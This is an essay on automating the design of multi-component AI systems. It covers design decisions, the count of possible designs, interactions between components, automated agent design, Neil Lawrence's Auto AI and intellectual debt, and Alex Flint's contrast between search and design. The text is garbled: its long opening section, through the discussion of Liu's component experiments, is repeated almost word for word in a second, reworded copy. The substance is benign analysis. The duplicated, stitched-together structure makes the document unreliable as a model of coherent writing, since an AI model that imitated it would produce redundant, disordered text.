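# Should the Design of Complex AI Systems Be Automated, and What Is Lost If It Is?

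## What designing a system of interacting AI components involves

Automated design of AI systems means using one AI to choose which models and tools another contains, what instructions they receive and how they pass work to one another. The subject has grown because many AI products no longer consist of a single model. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a compound AI system as one that tackles its task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a document search or another external tool. Their colleagues at the software company Databricks had found that 60% of language-model applications used some form of document retrieval and 30% used a chain of several steps.

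A component is any part with its own function, such as a model, a prompt (the written instructions the model receives), a tool or a memory store. An agent is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over several steps, and it can also be a component. Several agents that divide work and exchange messages form a multi-agent system. Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, connects these parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds each prompt, runs the tools the model selects and controls which memories reach the model. *Phronix* (2026) points out that the agent has to reconstruct from scratch whatever the harness leaves out at a given step.

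Such choices have large effects even when the model stays the same. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) held the model and the task fixed and varied only the architecture. An answer took between 1.1 and 62 times as long as a direct call to the model, depending on how the work was organised. The overall score varied between 6.1% and 23.8% with the choice of memory.

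### The decisions in one small assistant

Suppose an electricity company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. It has six components: a model that writes the answers, a prompt, a tool that searches the company's documents, a memory of earlier conversations, a checker that reads each draft before the customer does, and a router that sends each question down a short path or a long one (opening hours need no search, a disputed bill does). Whoever designs it faces at least these decisions:

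- What is the assistant for? The company may care most about correct answers, or about quick ones, or about fewer phone calls. It also has to say what the assistant must never do, such as promise a refund.
- How should the work divide? One model call could do everything, or each job could have its own step. The AI company Anthropic, in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), recommends trying a single agent first and splitting the work only where that agent falls short. Its earlier guide, *Building effective agents*, reports that the most successful teams it had worked with used simple patterns and no complex frameworks.
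- Which component does what, and with what share of the budget? The checker might run on the same model as the writer or on a cheaper one. If an answer must arrive within 100 milliseconds, Zaharia and colleagues ask, should the search get 20 of them and the model 80, or the other way round?
- Which components pass work to which? The checker could see the retrieved documents or only the draft. The memory could feed the router, the writer, both or neither.
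- How does a design earn its score? The company could count correct answers to 200 old questions and subtract something for cost and delay.
- When does revision stop? The question arises for the checker and the writer, who could trade drafts forever, and again for the designer. Anthropic advises setting a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold beforehand, because a checker can go on finding minor faults long after quality has levelled off.

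Designers have no standard architecture to copy. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found that 21 used a single agent, while the other 49 were split among seven different arrangements for creating and directing further agents. Memory designs varied as much, and the most common, a hybrid of several methods, appeared in only 19 projects.

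These decisions belong to different kinds of work, and a company can delegate some without the rest. A requirement states what a system must or must not do. Design is the choice of components and connections that should meet the requirements, implementation turns the design into running code, and testing checks the resulting system against the requirements. Implementation is the easiest to delegate by itself, because a coding agent can write the router from a one-page description without changing the person's design. A company can also delegate design while keeping control of the requirements, provided it has written them so that a program can score a system against them.

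Running a thousand test questions is clerical work, but choosing the questions and deciding what counts as a right answer amount to setting the system's requirements. If the same AI designs the system and chooses the test questions, the company learns little from a high score.

Requirements depend on preferences that inspecting the system will not reveal. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, contrast a startup's coding assistant, whose makers may accept slightly worse answers for a large saving, with a clinical system, whose makers may put reliability above everything else. An AI can draft either list of requirements, but it cannot find out from the software which list the owner wants. In practice, design can also reveal requirements that nobody had thought to write down. The electricity company may discover that it objects to its assistant discussing competitors'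 tariffs only when a first version does so.

### Counting the designs

Give each of the six components five options, as a designer might after an afternoon's reading:

| Component | Five options |
| --- | --- |
| Model | five models of different size and price |
| Prompt | brief; with worked examples; step by step; with a list of prohibitions; with compulsory citations |
| Search tool | by keyword; by meaning; both; both with re-ranking; company documents plus the web |
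| Memory | current conversation; running summary; saved files; searchable database; a mixture |
| Checker | fixed rules; the same model again; a different model; two models voting; comparison with the source documents |
| Router | by topic; by length; by a small classifier; by a cheap model; by a strong model |

That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 selections. Six components form 15 pairs, and each pair is either linked or not, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of connection. Multiplying the two numbers gives exactly 512 million designs.

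The figure is rough, overcounting in some ways and undercounting in others. It includes some nonsensical designs, but removing every design in which part of the system has no connection to the rest still leaves 417 million. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as graphs whose links have a direction and can switch on or off depending on the question. Accounting for direction alone turns 15 possible links into 30 and raises the count to 16.8 trillion. The limit of five prompts also keeps the figure low.

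Hua and colleagues paid $51.90 to test all 81 combinations of nine models in two roles on 199 questions, or about 64 cents per combination. At that price, the electricity company would spend about $328 million to test all 512 million of its designs. Their best general-purpose search method needed 62–76% fewer evaluations than testing every combination, but the same reduction would still leave the company with a bill of at least $79 million. Any designer of the assistant, human or machine, will therefore leave nearly all the possible designs untested.

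### Why a designer cannot simply pick the best of each part

The number of possible designs would not be a problem if components did not affect one another. A designer could then compare the five options for each component, try each link on and off, and finish after about 45 tests.

The clearest case against this shortcut comes from Hua and colleagues, who built a question-answering system with a planner that breaks up the question and a solver that searches for the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was individually the strongest of the nine models they tested, but the system scored only 31.71% when Opus filled both roles. The best of all 81 combinations scored 74.27%, with Ministral 3 8B, the cheapest model, as planner and Opus as solver. According to the logs, the gap arose because Opus, as planner, tended to answer from what it already knew. In seven of its nine pairings as planner, the system never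 called the solver. Hua and colleagues did not report trying a firmer prompt, which might well have fixed this. If it would have, the right choice of planner also depends on the prompt.

Components do not always interact so strongly. A mathematics system in the same study paired an answering model with a critic. When Opus wrote the answers, results varied by at most 2.9 percentage points across all nine possible critics, so a designer could have chosen the critic on price alone.

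Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, looked for interaction more systematically by testing all 32 subsets of five common components: planning instructions, a search tool, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (an instruction to review each step). On questions that need facts from several documents, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.233 over ten runs with the search tool alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding reflection lowered the score to 0.193. When the model already had both the search tool and structured reasoning, adding reflection changed the score very little, from 0.215 to 0.220. With a 70-billion-parameter model, adding reflection to the search tool raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though that comparison rests on a single run.

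Some of Liu's evidence points the other way. A simple formula that gives each component a fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of which others are present, accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the small model's 32 scores. I would not read too much into this, since most of the variation comes from the search tool, without which the system hardly functions. But on a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations that Liu tested mostly scored alike, so the effect may fade as models improve. Liu also claims that a designer who starts with the tool and adds parts one at a time gets stuck on mathematics problems, but the paper's figures do not support this. The tool alone scores 0.22, adding reflection raises the score to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best of all, so a designer adding one part at a time would have found the best combination.

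## What designing a system of interacting AI components involves

Automated design of AI systems means using one AI to choose another's models and tools, the instructions they receive and how they pass work to one another. The subject has grown because many AI products no longer consist of a single model. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a compound AI system as one that tackles its task with several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, a document search or another external tool. Their colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of language-model applications retrieved documents in some form and 30% used a chain of several steps.

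A component is any part with its own job, such as a model, a prompt (the written instructions the model receives), a tool or a memory store. An agent is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over several steps, and it can also be a component. Several agents that divide work and exchange messages form a multi-agent system. Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, connects these parts. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds each prompt, runs the tools the model calls and controls which memories reach the model. *Phronix* (2026) points out that the agent has to reconstruct from scratch whatever the harness leaves out at a given step.

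Such choices have large effects even when the model stays the same. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) held the model and the task fixed and varied only the architecture. An answer took between 1.1 and 62 times as long as a direct call to the model, depending on how the architecture organised the work. The overall score varied between 6.1% and 23.8%, depending on the choice of memory.

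### The decisions in one small assistant

Suppose an electricity company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. It has six components: a model that writes the answers, a prompt, a tool that searches the company's documents, a memory of earlier conversations, a checker that reads each draft before the customer does, and a router that sends each question down a short path or a long one (opening hours need no search, a disputed bill does). Whoever designs it faces at least these decisions:

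- What is the assistant for? The company may care most about correct answers, or about quick ones, or about fewer phone calls. It also has to say what the assistant must never do, such as promise a refund.
- How should the work divide? One model call could do everything, or each job could have its own step. The AI company Anthropic, in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), recommends trying a single agent first and splitting the work only where that agent falls short. Its earlier guide, *Building effective agents*, reports that the most successful teams it had worked with used simple patterns and no complex frameworks.
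- Which component does what, and with what share of the budget? The checker might run on the same model as the writer or on a cheaper one. If an answer must arrive within 100 milliseconds, Zaharia and colleagues ask, should the search get 20 of them and the model 80, or the other way round?
- Which components pass work to which? The checker could see the retrieved documents or only the draft. The memory could feed the router, the writer, both or neither.
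- How does a design earn its score? The company could count correct answers to 200 old questions and subtract something for cost and delay.
- When does revision stop? The writer and the checker could trade drafts forever, and so could the designer and the test results. Anthropic advises setting a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold beforehand, because a checker can go on finding minor faults long after quality has levelled off.

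Designers have no standard architecture to copy. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found that 21 used a single agent, while the other 49 used seven different arrangements for creating and directing additional agents. Memory designs varied as much, and the most common, a hybrid of several methods, appeared in only 19 projects.

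These decisions belong to different kinds of work, and a company can delegate some without the rest. Requirements are statements of what a system must or must not do. Design is choosing components and connections to meet those requirements, implementation is turning the design into running code, and testing is checking the result against the requirements. Implementation is the easiest to hand over by itself, because a coding agent can write the router from a one-page description without changing the person's design. A company can also hand over design and keep control of the requirements, if it has written them so that a program can score a design against them.

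Running a thousand test questions is clerical work, but choosing those questions and deciding what counts as a right answer amounts to setting requirements. If the company has the same AI design the system and choose the test questions, it learns little from a high score.

Requirements depend on what the system's owner wants. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a startup's coding assistant, whose makers may accept slightly worse answers for a large saving, with a clinical system, whose makers may put reliability above everything else. An AI can draft either list of requirements, but it cannot find out from the software which list the owner wants. In practice, designing a system can also reveal requirements that nobody had thought to write down. The electricity company, for example, may discover that it objects to its assistant discussing competitors'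 tariffs only when a first version does so.

### Counting the designs

Give each of the six components five options, as a designer might after an afternoon's reading:

| Component | Five options |
| --- | --- |
| Model | five models of different size and price |
| Prompt | brief; with worked examples; step by step; with a list of prohibitions; with compulsory citations |
| Search tool | by keyword; by meaning; both; both with re-ranking; company documents plus the web |
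| Memory | current conversation; running summary; saved files; searchable database; a mixture |
| Checker | fixed rules; the same model again; a different model; two models voting; comparison with the source documents |
| Router | by topic; by length; by a small classifier; by a cheap model; by a strong model |

That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 selections. Six components also form 15 pairs, and each pair is either linked or not, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of connection. Multiplying the two numbers gives 512 million designs.

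The figure is a rough estimate. It includes some designs that make no sense, though removing every design in which part of the system has no connection to the rest still leaves 417 million. It also omits many possible designs. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as graphs whose links have a direction and can switch on or off depending on the question. Adding direction alone raises the number of possible links from 15 to 30 and the number of designs to 16.8 trillion. Allowing more than five prompts would raise it further.

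Hua and colleagues paid $51.90 to test nine models in each of two roles, 81 combinations in all, on 199 questions. At that price, about 64 cents per combination, the electricity company would spend some $328 million to test its 512 million designs. One of Hua and colleagues' search methods came close to the best accuracy with 62–76% fewer evaluations, but even a 76% reduction would leave the company with a bill of about $79 million. Any designer of the assistant, human or machine, will therefore leave nearly all the possible designs untested.

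### Why a designer cannot simply pick the best of each part

The number of possible designs would not be a problem if components did not affect one another. A designer could then compare the five options for each component, try each link on and off, and finish after about 45 tests.

The clearest case against this shortcut comes from Hua and colleagues, who built a question-answering system with a planner that decides how to proceed and a solver that has the search tools. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of their nine models individually, but it scored 31.71% when it filled both roles. With Ministral 3 8B, the cheapest planner in the test, and Opus as solver, the system scored 74.27%, the best of all 81 combinations. The logs show that the gap arose because Opus, as planner, tended to answer from what it already knew. In seven of its nine pairings as planner, the system never called the solver.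 A firmer prompt might well have fixed this, in which case the right choice of planner also depends on the prompt.

Components do not always interact so strongly. In the same study, a mathematics system paired an answering model with a critic. When Opus wrote the answers, the results with all nine possible critics were within 2.9 percentage points of one another, so a designer could have chosen the critic on price alone.

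Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, looked for interactions more systematically by testing all 32 subsets of five common components: planning instructions, a search tool, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (an instruction to review each step). On questions that need facts from several documents, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.233 over ten runs with the search tool alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding reflection lowered the score to 0.193. But when the model already had both the search tool and structured reasoning, adding reflection barely changed the score (0.215 before, 0.220 after). With a much larger Llama model, adding reflection to the search tool raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though that comparison rests on a single run.

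Some of Liu's evidence points the other way. A simple formula that gives each component a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever else is present, accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the small model's 32 scores. But most of that variation comes from the search tool, without which the system hardly functions, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. On a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations scored nearly alike, so the effect may fade as models improve. The paper's figures also contradict Liu's claim that a designer who starts from the tool and adds parts one at a time gets stuck on mathematics problems. The tool alone scores 0.22, adding reflection raises the score to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best of any combination, so a designer adding one part at a time could have reached it.

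Working part by part can therefore succeed if the designer judges each part inside the whole system. The method in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) does roughly this. It picks one module, gives it the model that seems to perform best there, and moves on until the budget runs out or nothing improves. *AgentFactory* (2026) likewise divides the problem into planning, tuning and workflow design, because a joint search over everything is too complex. Designers have no way of knowing beforehand whether a given system will behave like Hua's mathematics pair or like the planner and solver.

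An auditor faces the same difficulty. The auditor, who must be someone other than the designer, examines what the designer chose, why, and whether the result meets the requirements. Only one design goes into service, so the auditor can read and test it. But approving its components separately is not enough. An auditor who approved Opus as both planner and solver on its general record would have passed a system that got two questions in three wrong. If one component is later replaced, the whole system also needs to be reviewed for approval again.

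Explaining why a design was chosen is harder still. A design rationale is the recorded reason for choosing one design over its alternatives. When there are 512 million alternatives, often the only true reason is that the design scored best among the few that anybody tried. Automation can help by keeping better records. The software of Hua and colleagues can export every combination it evaluated, with accuracy, delay and estimated price, which is more than most human designers keep of their rejected drafts. But these scores don't tell an auditor why the chosen design did better than the others.

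### The three parts of automated design

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the field its usual definition, in which a search procedure explores a search space for the system that does best on an evaluation function. The search procedure may be plain arithmetic or a design agent, an AI that writes or revises the design of another AI system. Meta Agent Search, the program introduced in the paper, uses a design agent. The resulting agent, which does the actual work, is called the task agent. Hu and colleagues present their proposal as a successor to automated machine learning, which let programs choose the type and settings of a single predictive model, and to neural architecture search, which let them choose the internal layout of a neural network.

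The search space is the set of designs that the automated designer can produce. For the electricity company, it consists of the table above, which a person drew up, and the 15 links. If none of the table's options passes a distressed customer to a human employee, the search cannot produce an assistant that does so. Of the 26 methods that Lee and colleagues survey, half keep the structure a person laid out and adjust only what happens inside the components, mostly prompts. Others search over computer programs, which in theory can express any design, but people still restrict what counts as a candidate. In *GRAFT* (2026), for example, every candidate must be a Python program that takes in a task and returns an answer.

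The search procedure determines which candidates the designer tries next. It could sample at random, change one component at a time, or create new designs from the best earlier ones, as *GRAFT* does with a population of candidates. A person picks the procedure and pays for running it. *GRAFT* runs for a limited number of rounds, within a budget and stopping conditions that its users set in advance. If the electricity company allowed 20 candidates per round for 50 rounds, it would test at most 1,000 designs, or one in every 512,000 possible designs.

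The evaluation function is the score by which the automated designer ranks its candidates. Lee and colleagues write the whole task as a single expression: choose the system Φ that maximises

(1/N) Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

where q₁ to q_N are the test questions, mᵢ is the reference answer or other information for judging question i, and μ is the rule that turns an answer into a number. The designer finds Φ. People normally supply the rest. Hu and colleagues note that the score could cover cost, delay or safety, but that existing methods commonly use accuracy on a set of sample tasks. So the company's ban on promising refunds will influence the search only if somebody has turned it into points.

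The highest of many scores also overstates how good the winner is, because some scores are high by luck. In Liu's first run on the document questions, the tool with planning, structured reasoning and reflection came third of 32, but over ten runs it had the lowest average of the eleven combinations Liu compared. Careful developers therefore repeat their measurements and finish with a held-out test, on tasks the designer never saw while designing.

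### Three questions for every case

Anyone assessing an automated designer should first ask who set the requirements. In the example, the electricity company set them through the table, the test questions and the scoring rule, perhaps without noticing. A developer who copies a public benchmark because it is convenient also adopts somebody else's idea of a good answer.

Whether anyone can audit the design choices depends on what the designer recorded and on whether a person can understand the finished system well enough to explain why it works. If nobody can, its owners have what some writers call intellectual debt, the gap between being able to run a system and being able to explain it.

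The arithmetic search methods of Hua and colleagues each fit on a page, and a patient reader can check them line by line. As an alternative, their package lets a strong language model act as the designer and shortlist promising combinations before any testing. They warn that the reliability of this approach depends on whether the model's prior information about other models holds for the particular roles. A language model that relied on reputation would presumably have proposed Opus as the planner.

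## Neil Lawrence's Auto AI: automating design in order to explain the system

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, wanted to automate design to produce systems that their owners could explain, whereas most people who automate design want a more accurate or cheaper system. In *Auto AI*, a talk at the 2021 AI UK event, he argued that organisations no longer understood how their own software reached decisions, and that automatically built statistical models could restore that understanding. He had encountered the problem while working on Amazon's supply chain.

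### Why nobody can explain the whole

Amazon's original website ran on one large program, which had become hard to maintain by the early 2000s. In 2006 the company phased it out in favour of services, small programs that each do one job and send one another requests over a network. One team owns each service and is responsible for its output, speed and reliability. Engineers call this division of labour separation of concerns. The teams then need to talk to one another much less, which matters because, as Frederick Brooks observed in 1975, adding people to a late software project makes it later.

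The drawback, in Lawrence's words, is that "no one is concerned about the overall system itself". His example from Amazon is what he calls the "L4 to Q4 problem". A graduate engineer (level 4 in the company's grades) changes some code, and the company discovers the damage only when the fourth-quarter results come out. Every service may have met its specification throughout.

Lawrence calls the result intellectual debt and distinguishes it from technical debt, the inability to maintain a system. A bank that retrains its forecasting models on schedule for ten years avoids one source of technical debt, but it may still be unable to explain why it turned a customer down. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain introduced the term in his essay *Intellectual Debt* (2019). In a 2022 version he compares machine learning to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for most of a century before anyone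 could explain how it worked.

Zittrain traces intellectual debt largely to single models that give good answers without a theory behind them. Lawrence thinks engineers can deal with a single model if they know what it is for. They can change an input slightly and see how the output changes, work out what would have reversed a decision, and test the model's accuracy and fairness on chosen cases. He regards failing to do this as poor maintenance. He worries more about many models interacting after people have forgotten what each was for and other teams have put it to new uses. His later course notes, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, describe a driverless car that detects cyclists partly by how it classifies the road surface. Improving the road detector can make the cyclist detector worse, because the cyclist detector had adapted to the old road detector's quirks.

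Zittrain and Lawrence disagree less than this suggests. Zittrain also describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs each set a price based on the other's, until the cheaper copy of a used biology book was priced at more than $1.7 million. Each rule was simple enough to do by hand, so the problem came entirely from the interaction. Lawrence's confidence about single models also seems less justified now than it did in 2021, when his examples were forecasts of demand, income and spending. Changing an input slightly is much harder when the input is a page of text for a large language model. In *Mitigating Intellectual Debt in AI Systems*, a set of slides from 2026, Lawrence's colleague Christian Cabrera Jojoa calls the learned components "black boxes" that spread uncertainty through the software around them.

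### A refused loan

Lawrence uses a bank as an example. One service forecasts an applicant's income from salary and rent received, and another forecasts her spending on food, housing and entertainment. A third uses both forecasts, the bank's experience of lending and the regulator's rules to decide whether to lend, how much and on what terms.

Lawrence gives no figures, but an invented example shows how every part can pass its tests while the whole system gives the wrong answer. Suppose the applicant will earn £2,000 a month and spend £1,600, leaving £400, and the bank requires at least £300 to spare. Each forecasting team has to come within 5% of the true figure. The income forecast is 4% too low, at £1,920, and the spending forecast is 4% too high, at £1,664. Both teams have met their target, but the forecasts leave only £256 to spare, 36% below the true amount, so the bank wrongly refuses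 the loan.

Suppose also that the spending service began as a budgeting tool, and its team made it overestimate spending so that customers would not run short. The lending team later began using it for loans. The bank can tell the applicant that her spare income was too low, and each team can defend its own forecast. But nobody can tell her that she lost the loan because of a safety margin meant for budgeting, since it is no team's job to know that.

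The bank also cannot promise her that her health played no part. Lawrence points out that a bank in the EU may not use health status in setting loan terms, even indirectly. If regular pharmacy purchases raise the spending forecast, illness affects the decision even though no team looked at a medical record.

### From visible data to automatic redesign

Lawrence's remedy starts with the data that pass between services. In most software these data sit behind each service's interface, so finding out what the lending service relied on means reading its code. Under a data-oriented architecture, components declare all their inputs and publish their outputs to shared streams, which the surrounding system stores. In *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, a companion talk, Lawrence adds that a model's parameters must also be declared as inputs. His team at Amazon built a programming language,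 Milan, in which programmers must declare every connection between services. At the bank, a record of these connections would show that the budgeting tool's output flows into loan decisions.

Lawrence proposes using emulators to estimate what would have happened if things had been different, which a record of what did happen doesn't show. Emulators are statistical models that learn to imitate a component from examples of its inputs and outputs. Scientists already use them in place of slow simulations. The emulator approximates p(yᵢ | yⱼ), the probability of some quantities yᵢ in the system given others yⱼ, with s(yᵢ | yⱼ), and gives a measure of how uncertain the approximation is. Where that uncertainty is too large, the system runs the original component instead.

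Engineers can also chain emulators, carrying the uncertainty of each into the next, to predict how a change in one place will affect the final result. Suppose the refused applicant asks whether she would have got the loan if her rent had been £75 lower. One emulator predicts the income forecast with a standard error of £18, and another predicts the spending forecast with a standard error of £24. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the forecasts is √(18² + 24²) = £30. A predicted difference of £330 is one standard error above the £300 threshold, so the chance of approval is roughly 84%. The bank could give her that answer or run the real services to make sure.

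The last step is fully automated design. Any task can be divided in several ways, and Lawrence wants a statistical search, which he calls Bayesian system optimisation, to explore these divisions before deployment and keep refining the system afterwards. The bank might replace its two forecasts with one model that predicts spare income directly. That model's team would be responsible for the 36% error that the two separate teams never saw.

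People usually build emulators by hand, one for each question. Lawrence wants to automate the work because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the size of the system. He doesn't count them, but a count follows from his notation. In any question, each recorded quantity is given, asked about or left out. With n quantities, that makes 3ⁿ combinations, minus the 2ⁿ that ask about nothing. Six quantities therefore allow 665 questions, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion.

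Hardly anyone will ever ask most of these questions, but the bank cannot know which ones a customer or regulator will ask, so Lawrence wants software that builds an emulator on demand and reuses parts of earlier ones. He also hopes automation will help organisations without large engineering departments, such as SafeBoda, a motorcycle-taxi company in Kampala. He would like a small team to be able to maintain SafeBoda's software safely.

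### Can the bank trust the emulators?

An emulator is another model that somebody has to check. Lawrence warns in his course notes that a machine-learning model has a "sell-by date", because the population it learned from changes. The same must be true of emulators. Once the income team retrains its forecaster, every emulator of the old version imitates a component that is no longer in use, and its stated uncertainty may stay misleadingly small because it is based on old examples.

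In Lawrence's favour, an emulator is much easier to check than the model it imitates. The bank has to wait months to see what the customer earns before it can check an income forecast, but it can check the emulator immediately by running the forecaster on the same application and comparing the two answers. Checking a chain of emulators takes more work because small errors can accumulate, but the bank can still compare the chain with the real system on a sample of cases.

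It is less clear what to do about questions that nobody asks. If no one suspects that pharmacy purchases might matter, no one will request the emulator that would show that they do. If the bank holds no health data, it cannot test directly whether its decisions depend on health. Lawrence would also run programs that watch every stream for unusual values, without anyone having to think of a question first. These would catch a sudden change in the spending forecasts, but they would miss a bias that had been there from the first day, because it would be part of the normal pattern.

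People also want different things from an explanation. The applicant may be satisfied to hear that a lower rent would have got her the loan. An engineer wants to know which component to repair, and an auditor may want to know why the bank divided the task as it did. Emulators are more useful to the applicant and the engineer than to the auditor. If a search chose the division, the only recorded reason may be its score. Alex Flint's distinction between search and design, the subject of the next section, centers on this difficulty. Emulators could still estimate how the rejected divisions would have behaved, which would give the auditor more information than a list of scores.

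### What the group built

Before the talk, Lawrence's team at Amazon had released Milan and Emukit, a separate package for building emulators. He planned to combine them. The UK government lists his Cambridge project among its Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships, and the resulting AutoAI Programme promised "a new AI design and engineering paradigm".

The group's early work focused on making data visible. For *Real-world Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Cabrera, Paleyes and colleagues narrowed 34,932 papers to 45 machine-learning systems in real use and looked for nine data-oriented principles in each. About 60% of the systems kept their information in a shared data model, but only four followed all nine principles. Most papers on deployed systems don't mention data-oriented architecture, so engineers seem to adopt parts of it for their own reasons. Lawrence's first step therefore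 looks practical, though the survey did not test whether it makes a system easier to explain.

Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs*, came closest to the chains of emulators. They observed that if a program declares all its data flows, the resulting diagram also shows what can affect what. Each component then becomes a conditional probability, which is also what an emulator approximates. They tested this on a program that processes car-insurance claims, first breaking one component so that it labelled every low-value claim as simple. This changed the payouts, and their method scored how much each data stream had contributed to the change. Over 30 repetitions, the broken component's output stream had the highest average score. When they instead raised customers' claim amounts by 50%, the method correctly identified the input as the source.

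In *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems*, Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) extended this to five demonstrations, including an earthquake-monitoring dashboard that they slowed down on purpose and a DNA analysis. The method found the source of the fault in all five, though sometimes by a modest margin. In one run on the insurance program, it gave the right stream a probability of 50% and a neighbouring one 25%, so an engineer would still have had to look at both. None of the systems had more than 20 nodes. The method can't handle loops, so it couldn't be used on the electricity company's assistant if its writer and checker pass drafts back and forth. Paleyes and Lawrence judged it not ready for production.

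All of these tests diagnose a fault after somebody notices that the output has changed. Paleyes and colleagues also explain how to predict the effects of a change before making it. They imagine a coffee retailer that wants to replace its demand forecast but fears that other programs have adapted to the old one. They did not test this use, and they left for future work the kind of explanation the refused applicant would want.

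By 2024 the plan had changed. *Self-sustaining Software Systems (S4)* (Cabrera, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2024) proposes linking three sources of knowledge: the running system's data, a structured record of its requirements and design decisions, and a language model trained on software engineering and on that particular system. People would question the language model in ordinary words, and a software agent would repair and adapt the system. The proposal is a concept without a prototype. The record of design decisions is an improvement, since an auditor could use it to find out why the bank divided the task as it did. But the system now relies on a language model for much of the explaining, and Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can invent things and answer the same question differently each time. An emulator at least provides a measure of its own uncertainty.

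The 2026 slides again show working software. Cabrera Jojoa presents DOAgent, a library for multi-agent systems in which agents communicate through shared records. A record can identify the agent that created it, what it was derived from, the tools the agent used and the team responsible. In the test he shows, a few agents explore a small grid and publish what they find. An analyst can work out from the records alone which agent made each discovery and which moves were wasted. The records don't necessarily show why an agent chose a move, since the library treats explanations of decisions as optional. The test is also much simpler than a bank's systems.

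Other researchers are still working on Lawrence's first step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that standard tracing tools don't fully capture much of what matters in agent systems, such as retrieved passages, stored memories and messages between agents. *AgentTrails* (2026) tries to reconstruct the dependencies from an agent's logs, but there is no agreed set of correct answers to check the reconstructions against.

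Lawrence's course notes, which date from 2024 or later, still describe the fusion of Milan and Emukit as future work, although he may have reused an old passage. The accompanying slides recommend simpler safeguards for agents, none of which requires an emulator: an owner and a version number for every model and agent, an audit trail, a pause when the agent is unsure, and a way to switch it off.

None of the group's later experiments include the search over different ways of dividing a task. Hu and colleagues do explore such divisions in their agent search, but whoever reads the winning code has to explain it.

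## Alex Flint's distinction between search and design

Lawrence would let a statistical search divide up the bank's work and then use emulators to explain the result. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, gives reasons to think an explanation added afterwards comes too late. In his August 2020 essay *Search versus design*, he argues that people can trust a complicated system only if they can understand how it works, and that search tends to produce systems they can't understand.

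Flint uses "search" to mean trying many candidates and keeping the one that scores highest, as the automated designers described so far do. He also counts ordinary neural network training as search, which adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time towards a better score.

Flint describes design as alternating between construction and factorization. Construction means putting materials together until something works. Factorization means rearranging the result into parts that people can use without remembering what happens inside them. A programmer might write one long function until it runs, then move part of it into a separate function with a one-line description, and build on that. Programmers who only construct end up with tangled code. But construction is also how they learn what their materials can do, so those who factorize too early divide up a problem they don't yet understand.

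Flint builds his argument on three definitions:

- A helpful story is an account of an artifact that is both simple and accurate. "Simple" means easy for a person to grasp. "Accurate" means that people who treat the artifact as if it were as simple as the story will not come to harm or be surprised. As far as possible, the story should also reveal the direction in which it is imprecise.
- An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it.
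- A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them.

A car is a comprehensible artifact because its engine and gearbox can each be explained simply, and so can the parts inside them. A neural network that tells dogs from cats is an abstraction layer, since anyone can use it knowing only that it takes a picture and returns a label. But it is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody knows how to divide it into parts that can each be explained simply.

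The clause about imprecision matters for Lawrence's bank. "Predicts spending to within 5%" was a simple and true description of the budgeting service, but it was not a helpful story by Flint's standard, because the lending team couldn't learn from it that the errors were deliberately skewed upwards.

### Two ways to sort numbers

Flint imagines needing a program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest, in a setting where one wrong answer would be deadly. In this scenario, he has never heard of the textbook sorting methods. He could train a neural network under ideal conditions, since he can generate unlimited examples and knows the right answer to each. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not use it, because his tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and he would not know what the network does beyond those limits.

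Some arithmetic supports Flint. There are 10³⁰ possible lists of ten numbers between 1 and 1,000, so a billion tests would cover one in 10²¹ of them. Still, if the network passes three million random tests without an error, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million such lists, though that confidence doesn't extend to lists of eleven numbers.

Flint's alternative is to write the program by hand. He doesn't give one, but a short one needs only two parts. One part finds the smallest number in a list. The other moves that number to the end of a new list and repeats the process until the old list is empty. The story is that after k rounds the new list holds the k smallest numbers in order. This is trivially true when k is 0. Each round keeps it true, because the number that moves is at least as large as those moved before it. The argument works for a list of any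 length, and a reader can check the two parts separately.

Flint admits that the comparison favours design, because people mostly use machine learning for problems that nobody knows how to solve directly. He uses the comparison to show where confidence in a program comes from.

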